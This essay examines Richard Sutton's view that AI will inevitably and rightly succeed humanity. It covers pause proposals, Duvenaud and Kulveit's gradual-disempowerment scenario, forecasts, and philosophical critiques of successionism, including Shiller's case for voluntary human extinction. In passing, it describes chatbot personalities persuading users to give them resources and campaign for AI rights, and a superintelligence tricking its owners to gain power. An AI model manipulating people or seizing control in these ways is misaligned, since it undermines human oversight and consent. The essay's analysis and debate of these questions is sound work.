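The forecaster Eli Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, show China that the United States is serious, and negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, has also called for a negotiated freeze with China. If safety does take many years,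 Lifland is right that one country can't secure that time alone while a rival keeps going.

Commercial interests could both help and hinder a slowdown in AI development. Maya Mikhailov, who runs an AI company, told PYMNTS that most business customers don't use the newest models, so the leading companies could save billions by training fewer of them. Those savings would make a slowdown easier for the companies to accept. But smaller companies told NPR that a freeze would lock in the leaders' advantage, and four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies made an illegal deal to slow development.

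Sutton's claim about coordination therefore describes the world of December 2026 fairly well, since no binding agreement stops anyone from building superintelligence. It is less convincing as a prediction about all of the future. Leading companies are asking for laws that would slow them down, even though competition should make them resist. Sutton is also a participant in the debate, and in the abstract of his talk *The future of AI* he opposes centralised control based on fear. According to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he recommends "decentralized cooperation" instead. If enough people believed that nobody could prevent succession, fewer would try, which would make succession more likely.

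### Does power go to the most intelligent?

In the interview, Sutton states that the most intelligent will gain power but doesn't argue for it. The history of humans and other apes supports him. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide. Among humans, intelligence and power are much less closely linked. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud notes that John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the twentieth century, did not take over the Earth. Sutton himself remarked that most people have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons, and the few who do are not the most intelligent people alive.

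A reasoner also needs resources to act on its conclusions, and an AI system's owners may control its computers, electricity and money. Sutton could reply that the gap in intelligence between a superintelligence and people would be far larger than the gaps among people, so it could persuade or trick its owners. That is plausible for a system that seeks power, but not for one like Good's docile machine.

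### Handing over control piece by piece

Humans might lose power even to obedient machines. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through small steps, without hostile AI or a sudden jump in its abilities. Duvenaud, a co-author, explains how each step might look sensible. Companies would replace workers with cheaper machines. Politicians would take more and more advice from AI because those who did would be more effective. In his view, states have treated their citizens well for the past few centuries because they needed them as workers and soldiers, and that need would disappear.

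Wiblin objected that if humans own the AI systems, the profits will go to humans. Duvenaud replied that English aristocrats owned the land and had all the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings once held absolute power and became figureheads. Humans who owned a machine economy but neither ran nor understood it might also find that their legal rights mattered less and less.

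People could become richer at first and still lose out later. Suppose they begin with all the income in an economy. Their income then grows by 2% a year, while the whole economy, increasingly run by machines for machines, grows by 20%. After 30 years people have 1.8 times their original income, but the economy is 237 times as large, so their share is under 1%. Cheap goods would keep people comfortable for a while. But if the price of land or energy rose in line with the economy, they could no longer afford what they had before. Duvenaud imagines that a government might come to think it selfish for a few people to occupy an acre that could support millions of virtual beings.

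The comparison with aristocrats has a weakness, because aristocrats lost out to other people, who had their own ambitions and legal rights. Machines that do what their owners want have neither, so the wealth might go to whichever humans controlled the most machines. That would be terrible for everyone else, but it would not end human dominance. Duvenaud answers that competition would force owners and governments to put effectiveness before human interests, regardless of what they wanted. His argument therefore depends on the same failure to coordinate as Sutton's.

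*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress. People who were losing their jobs and political rights might interrupt it. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise to do so and fail, because they would have no workable way to slow automation. He admits that he has no decisive argument that humans couldn't keep a small share forever. Kulveit and colleagues think people can avoid the danger with enough research, regulation and international coordination. Gradual disempowerment is a good reason to doubt that owning the machines guarantees control, but it doesn't make losing control inevitable. It might not produce a successor either, if competition decided most of what happened, rather than human or artificial reasoning.

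### Futures without a machine successor

Lasting human control is one alternative, but any limit on AI would have to hold for a very long time. If a ban had a 1% chance of failing each year, it would have a 63% chance of failing within a century and almost certainly fail within a thousand years. The outlook is better if the risk of failure falls as institutions improve. If that risk were 20% in the first century and halved every century after that, the ban would have about a 65% chance of never failing.

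Improving technology could increase the danger instead. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, then after ten years a system that now needs an enormous data centre could be trained with about 1/59,000 of the computing power. A ban that covered only large data centres would soon be useless, so governments would have to restrict research as well.

People might also enhance themselves. Sutton counts augmented humans as successors, but if nearly everyone could get the same improvements, humans would still be dominant, just as they were after learning to write. If a small group became far more capable and took power, that group would be everyone else's successor. Genetic enhancement alone is probably too slow to keep up with machines, because each round of choosing embryos normally takes a human generation. OpenAI's proposal would let the limits on AI rise as human abilities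 grow, so enhancement could also be a way of keeping control of AI.

Civilisation might end before anything replaces it. Dick cites estimates that an asteroid or comet large enough to destroy civilisation may hit the Earth once every 300,000 years, or about a 1 in 3,000 chance per century. The dangers people create, which Klotz emphasises, are probably greater. The philosopher John Leslie gave civilisation a 70% chance of surviving the next five centuries, which is a risk of about 7% per century, though he thought it might last millions of years if it survived that long. Dick was more optimistic and expected some part of civilisation to survive even a nuclear war.

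Such a risk matters even if there is unlimited time to build a successor. Suppose that in each century there is a 14% chance that a successor takes over and a 7% chance that civilisation ends first. The successor then comes first in only two-thirds of cases. The absence of a world government, which Sutton uses to argue that succession is inevitable, also makes civilisation more likely to end first, because rivals who can't agree on AI may also fail to prevent a nuclear war. An AI system could also cause human extinction and then break down because nobody is left to run its power stations.

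### What forecasters have predicted

Forecasts about AI vary widely, partly because people are predicting different events.

| Forecaster | What would happen | When, or how likely |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | A machine far surpasses people at every intellectual activity | More likely than not by 2000 |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Machines become as complex as people, and later go far beyond them | The first part within a century |
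| Frank Tipler, 1994 | A machine is at least as intelligent as a person | In about thirty-odd years |
| Dick, 2003 | Most intelligence is artificial | Almost certain if civilisation lasts 1,000 years after the first electronic computers |
| Chalmers, 2010 | People create human-level AI | Within centuries, barring disasters or a decision to stop |
| Cotra, 2020 | AI transforms the economy | Centred on the 2050s |
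| Sutton | Something resembling AGI exists | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040 |
| Duvenaud, 2025 | Much of what humanity values is destroyed | 70–80% by 2100 |

BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* gives Sutton's odds. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he expects superintelligent agents to take several decades to develop, and longer if they are to design and replicate things without prompting.

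Most of these forecasts are only about ability, so they could come true while people stayed in charge. Duvenaud's is about what people lose, and it would come true even if everyone died and nothing more intelligent took over. He thinks the most likely course is that people give up some control gradually, then lose the rest when an AI system turns out not to share their aims.

The table is also a biased sample, since people who expect machines never to match humans have no date to give. Good's forecast for the twentieth century was wrong. Tipler's forecast period of thirty-odd years ends between the mid-2020s and the early 2030s, and present systems match or exceed people at some kinds of reasoning but not others. Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable sets no deadline, so it can't be proved wrong by a missed date, as Good's forecast was.

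## Would succession by a greater intelligence be good?

Sutton predicts that AI will succeed humans, and he thinks people should welcome it. The second claim needs a separate argument, because something can be inevitable and still be bad. Natural selection favours whatever reproduces, whether or not it is good, so evolution doesn't support some people's argument that humans should give way to something higher, as earlier species supposedly did. A better argument is that artificial minds could have very good lives. If they can be conscious, that is a strong reason to create them, but a much weaker reason to let them replace humanity.

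### The jellyfish's mistake

In Daniel Quinn's novel *Ishmael* (1992), an anthropologist visits the Earth half a billion years ago and asks a jellyfish how its people explain the world. The jellyfish insists that they believe only in observation, logic and the scientific method. It then describes the origin of the universe, the solar system and the first microbes, and turns pink with pride as it reaches the climax, in which "finally jellyfish appeared!"

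The joke is on people who think evolution was leading up to humans. But an argument posted online goes further. It suggests that humans are like the jellyfish, at the top of the ladder for now, with higher forms of sentience still to come. If humans disappeared and a higher form lived on, that would count as a success, and trying too hard to preserve humanity might prevent it. The reasoning is roughly as follows:

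1. Earlier forms of life gave way to higher ones.
2. Humans are one more stage in the same process.
3. Humans should therefore accept giving way to something higher.

The history is wrong. Evolution is a tree rather than a ladder, and no later animal replaced jellyfish, which still live in the sea and are not ancestors of humans. Most dinosaurs died out after an asteroid hit the Earth, and this would have happened however valuable they were.

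Even a more accurate history wouldn't show that succession would be good without another premise, either that what evolves later is better or that what is more intelligent is better. The first is doubtful, because tapeworms evolved from free-living worms that had a gut, and hardly anyone considers them an improvement. The second is more plausible, but a very intelligent being could still be cruel or miserable. And if greater intelligence were enough to justify replacing others, clever people would be justified in replacing everyone else.

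### From facts to values

The philosopher David Hume described this kind of gap in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He complained that writers on morality move without explanation from how things are to how they ought to be. He argued that "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", so the writer has to explain where it comes from. Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* quotes the passage at length.

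The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* reports that few passages in Hume have caused more controversy than the one about moving from "is" to "ought". On the most common twentieth-century reading, he meant that no moral conclusion follows from facts alone. Other scholars think he meant that reason can't discover right and wrong without feelings of approval and disapproval, though people who already have moral ideas may draw moral conclusions from facts. The argument from evolution is incomplete on either reading. Even if AI will be more intelligent than people, it doesn't follow that people should make way for it unless someone adds a moral premise or shows that people who understood the outcome would approve of it.

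The biologist T. H. Huxley, who had spent decades defending Darwin's theory, argued in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics* that moral feelings had evolved but so had immoral ones, so a thief follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. He also thought the phrase "survival of the fittest" misled people, because "fittest" sounds like "best" when it only means best adapted to the conditions. If the northern hemisphere grew cold enough, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. Similarly, if simple programs that quickly copied themselves displaced both people and more capable AI, they would be the fittest, but that wouldn't make the change an improvement.

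Huxley concluded that moral progress depends on fighting natural selection, because acting morally means helping as many others as possible to survive. The philosopher John Dewey argued in an 1898 reply, also called *Evolution and Ethics*, that some of Huxley's own remarks show he did not hold to this opposition strictly. It is hard to hold strictly, because sympathy evolved too, and people need it to restrain the strong. But Huxley's main point doesn't depend on morality and nature being opposed. People still have to decide which of their evolved tendencies to encourage, and they can't decide that just by knowing where the tendencies came from.

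The philosopher G. E. Moore took this further in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). His main example was Herbert Spencer, a popular writer who often used "more evolved" to mean "higher". Spencer claimed to have shown that some kinds of conduct were morally better, when he had shown at most that they were more evolved. Elsewhere Spencer said that more evolved conduct is better only if life is pleasant on the whole. Moore pointed out that this is a different claim and needs its own proof. He used the term "naturalistic fallacy" for treating "good" as if it meant something like "more evolved" or "pleasant".

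Moore accepted that someone could believe, without committing a fallacy, that evolution has in fact produced better and better things. But that belief is itself a moral judgment. To defend it, the person would have to work out what is good and then compare species, and by then evolution would add little to the argument. Moore also warned that later forms need not be better in every way, even if they are better on the whole. A successor could therefore be an improvement and still lack something valuable that humans have.

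None of this shows that succession would be bad. Evolution gave people a strong desire for descendants, but that doesn't prove that humanity should continue, just as the rise of mammals doesn't prove that humanity should end.

### Better lives

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues for succession in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) without making the mistake. He says that artificial successors could have better lives, not that they would be better because they came later or were more intelligent. He assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds with any morally relevant feature they choose, including consciousness, love and creativity. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, unreasonable desires and physical decline with age.

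His moral premise is about future generations. Most people think it would be wrong to go on warming the planet for profit if later generations would lose far more than we gained. This is puzzling because a climate policy also affects who is born, by changing where people live and whom they meet. Someone born into the hotter world can't complain that a different policy would have given her a better life, since she would never have existed. If the policy is wrong, it must be because it leads to worse lives than another policy would, even though it makes no particular person worse off.

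Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this should also accept that we have reason to bring about much better lives when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. Otherwise we would count harms to the far future but ignore benefits. Nearly every major policy does some harm in the long run, so almost all of them would then be wrong, however much good they did.

Shiller then applies the principle to artificial minds. Human lives take up land, energy and materials that could support artificial creatures with far better lives. Once people can make such creatures, and the creatures use resources more efficiently than humans do, he thinks humanity should arrange its own extinction. He rules out force and suicide. People would have fewer and fewer children, or one generation would have none, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He leaves open whether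 anyone has a duty to do this, and says only that it would be the decent thing for the species to do.

Shiller answers several objections. One is that difficulty and failure give human lives their depth. He replies that designers could give artificial creatures as much difficulty as was good for them, and that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery by luck. Another is that people should improve humans instead. He answers that redesigning an existing body is harder than starting from scratch, and that improved humans would still need food and space. A third is that humans add valuable diversity to the world. He responds that artificial creatures could be even more varied, and that a small number of humans could remain.

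The argument is valid, but its assumptions are very strong. Developers can't yet give an AI system whatever character they like. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the new version flattered users too much.

Extinction would probably also be a significant loss for people. Much of what they do makes sense to them partly because others will come later. A scientist, for example, may start work on a disease that nobody will cure in her lifetime. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, calls the human-like lives that continue after our deaths a "collective afterlife", and argues that creating artificial offspring could make our own lives more meaningful. If so, the last humans might lose less than it seems. But people could have artificial offspring and still have human ones, so this is a better argument for creating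 artificial minds than for ending humanity.

### Worthy successors and artificial children

Shiller's view is a form of successionism, which holds that it would be good for a superior intelligence to replace humans, or that people should not resist it. The idea has supporters in the technology industry. Elon Musk has said that Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans to digital minds.

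The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, who interviews researchers about the distant future of AI, wants people to aim for a "worthy successor", a being so capable and morally valuable that they would gladly let it decide the future in place of humanity. His two main criteria are that it should be conscious and that it should keep expanding its "potentia", his word for the whole range of powers that living things use to survive and act. This expansion would let it discover kinds of value that humans can't imagine. He thinks human happiness and love are tiny compared with what such minds could experience.

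Requiring consciousness is sensible because it excludes machines that are merely clever. The emphasis on expanding abilities is harder to defend, since a being can use any ability well or badly. Most single measures of value give strange results when maximised. Suppose people valued complexity and measured it by the length of the shortest program that generates a thing. A page of random letters would then be more valuable than a page of any novel, because no program much shorter than the page could produce it.

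Some of Faggella's defenders say he is asking what kind of process should shape the future, rather than trying to maximise a formula. They think the answer may be neither humans alone nor AI alone. The question is fair, but for now people can only answer it with human values.

Sutton relies more on kinship. In his interview with Patel, he said we can choose whether to see AI systems as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to be horrified by them. He described the world today as pretty bad, so he is open to change, and he warned people against feeling that being here first entitles them to control the future.

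Patel replied that kinship alone is not a reason to welcome a successor. If the next generation were going to be Nazis, they would still be human, but we would not want to hand them power. He added that someone in Russia in the 1900s could have disliked the tsar and still wanted to know what kind of change was coming before supporting it. He would rather treat AI as good parents treat children, teaching it to be honest and to refuse to do harm, but not planning its whole life. Sutton questioned whether there are universal values to teach, but he agreed that it was very important for change to be voluntary.

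Patel's argument is stronger. If people are free to choose whether to see AI as offspring, calling it offspring doesn't show that it should inherit anything. Parents also need heirs because they grow old and die. Humanity as a whole doesn't age that way, so it can have children of both kinds without leaving the world to either.

### What the critics say

Jan Kulveit, who led the work on gradual disempowerment, lists several objections in an appendix to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. One is that most people want their own children to inherit the future, so replacing humanity would require force or trickery. Sutton and Shiller can answer that they want neither. But a voluntary replacement would probably never be complete. Suppose 99% of eight billion people decided to have no children. The remaining 80 million, growing by 1% a year, would number eight billion again after about 460 years.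 To complete the replacement, someone would have to stop the people who still wanted children from having them. People could voluntarily bring about a smaller humanity living among artificial minds, but that is much less than the extinction Shiller recommends.

Human agreement to succession would also mean little if AI systems had persuaded people to agree. Kulveit notes that some chatbot personalities have already persuaded users to give them resources and to campaign for AI rights. A system can become better at persuasion without learning anything about morality, so persuading people wouldn't show that it deserved to replace them.

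Another objection is that machines might not be conscious. Shiller suggests judging them as we judge animals, by how they behave and by the processes behind the behaviour. This would work fairly well for a machine that closely copied a brain, but it works badly for language models, which learned from people's descriptions of their feelings and could produce similar ones without feeling anything. Shiller accepts that it is very reasonable to doubt whether we could ever know if a machine is conscious, but he warns that critics who rely only on this doubt may have to change their minds if people come to understand consciousness better. Kulveit, who opposes succession, also thinks it is a mistake to flatly deny that AI could matter morally.

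The doubt is more serious because extinction is permanent. Suppose a proposed successor has a 70% chance of being conscious, and a century of research would show people how to build one that certainly was. Replacing humanity now would mean a 30% chance of leaving the world to machines that feel nothing. Waiting would delay succession by a century, in a future that might last millions of years, and would add the risk that civilisation ended in the meantime, which would be about 7% on Leslie's estimate. On these figures it is better to wait. Successionists could reply that the research might fail and the waiting might never end, but people could still build artificial minds while they waited, without replacing humanity with them.

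Kulveit also argues that humans are far from the limit of how wise they could become, individually or together, so any decision to hand over the world should wait until they are wiser. One reader of his post thought this conceded too much. The reader guessed that most people would not want their descendants to dwindle to nothing while AI prospered, even if human intelligence had reached its maximum.

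That reader may have been describing an attachment that needs no further justification. A mother doesn't have to show that her child is better than others to care for it, and she wouldn't exchange it for a happier one. Shiller answers that attachment to one's own kind has also led to prejudice against other races, the other sex and other species, and that people should try to set it aside.

He is right that attachment doesn't excuse cruelty, but it can justify some favouritism. A mother may feed her own child first, although she may not steal food from the neighbours' children. Similarly, people may go on having children instead of making room for artificial minds that nobody has created yet. If conscious AI systems already existed, attachment to humanity would not justify making them suffer.

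### Why the idea spreads

Most of Kulveit's post is about why successionism appeals to people, not whether it is true. He thinks it relieves several uncomfortable feelings. AI developers usually know the arguments that their work could lead to disaster, but they want to think of themselves as good. People dread a catastrophe and feel sad at the thought of becoming obsolete. They have also learned to associate technology with progress, and they want to be on the winning side. If AI is humanity's rightful heir, developers can see themselves as heroes and humanity's replacement as an achievement rather than a defeat. Kulveit expects ideas that ease such tensions to spread whether or not they are true.

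He supports this mainly with quotations from successionists, so the hypothesis is plausible but nobody has properly tested it. Even if it were correct, successionism could still be true, just as a patient who believes she will recover only because the alternative frightens her might still recover. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that it is bad form to explain opponents' beliefs psychologically before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same post about concern for AI safety. Kulveit told another critic that questions of value and the distant future are so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and often settle on ones that suit what they already believe. That is a good reason to check the arguments on every side carefully.

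An explanation like Kulveit's can weaken the case for succession that rests on AI developers' support for it. Suppose 10% of AI developers would come to favour succession whether it was good or bad. Finding that 10% favour it would then be no evidence either way, however well they understood the technology. Successionists could use the same reasoning against attachment to humanity, which natural selection would have given people whether or not it was justified. Both sides would then have to rely on the arguments about consent, consciousness and the value of different lives.

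### Three possible successors

Suppose first that a conscious, kind and happy successor lives beside humans and makes the most important decisions. Shiller's principle supports creating it, because it adds good lives to the world and does little harm to ours. If it keeps developing, it also meets Faggella's criteria. Humanity survives, so most of the objections no longer apply. The main drawback is that humans lose power. They would live like the subjects of a good king, with no way to remove him if he changed. Adults reasonably object to a ruler they can't dismiss, even one who treats them well, though Sutton might see this complaint as a sense of entitlement. If people could dismiss the successor, there would be little to object to, but humans would then have the final say, so it would not be fully dominant.

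Now suppose the same successor replaces humans. Its life is no better than before, so the only gain is the resources people would have used. Imagine the Earth can support either 10 billion people, each with a well-being of 5, or 100 billion artificial creatures, each with a well-being of 9. If the artificial creatures have all the resources, total well-being is 900 billion. If humans keep 1%, there are 100 million people and 99 billion artificial creatures, and the total is 891.5 billion, less than 1% lower. Keeping some humans would lower the total even less if the artificial creatures could live in space, because the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

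Anyone who gives even a little weight to people's wish to have descendants should prefer the world that contains both, though a strict maximiser would still point out that the difference of 8.5 billion equals the well-being of 1.7 billion people. A kind successor would presumably also prefer the world with both, unless people had freely decided to have no more children.

In the third case, a brilliant successor that has no experiences replaces everyone. It might prove every theorem and build machines around distant stars, but nothing would ever be good or bad for it. Someone who thinks greater intelligence is always better would have to call this a success, which is a strong reason to reject that premise. Shiller's argument does not support this outcome, which contains no well-being, and the successor fails Faggella's test of consciousness. Moore might have found some value in the outcome,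 since he argued in *Principia Ethica* that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody saw either. But he thought that by far the most valuable things we know of are the enjoyment of beautiful objects and of other people's company, and both require experience.

The same unfeeling machine could do a great deal of good if it worked for people instead of replacing them, much as Good's docile machine would. It would have no well-being of its own to weigh against theirs. But people might be unable to tell it from a conscious machine, because it could act kindly and describe joys it did not have. If they lived beside it and found out they had been wrong about it, they could change their plans, but nobody would be left to notice the mistake if it had replaced them.
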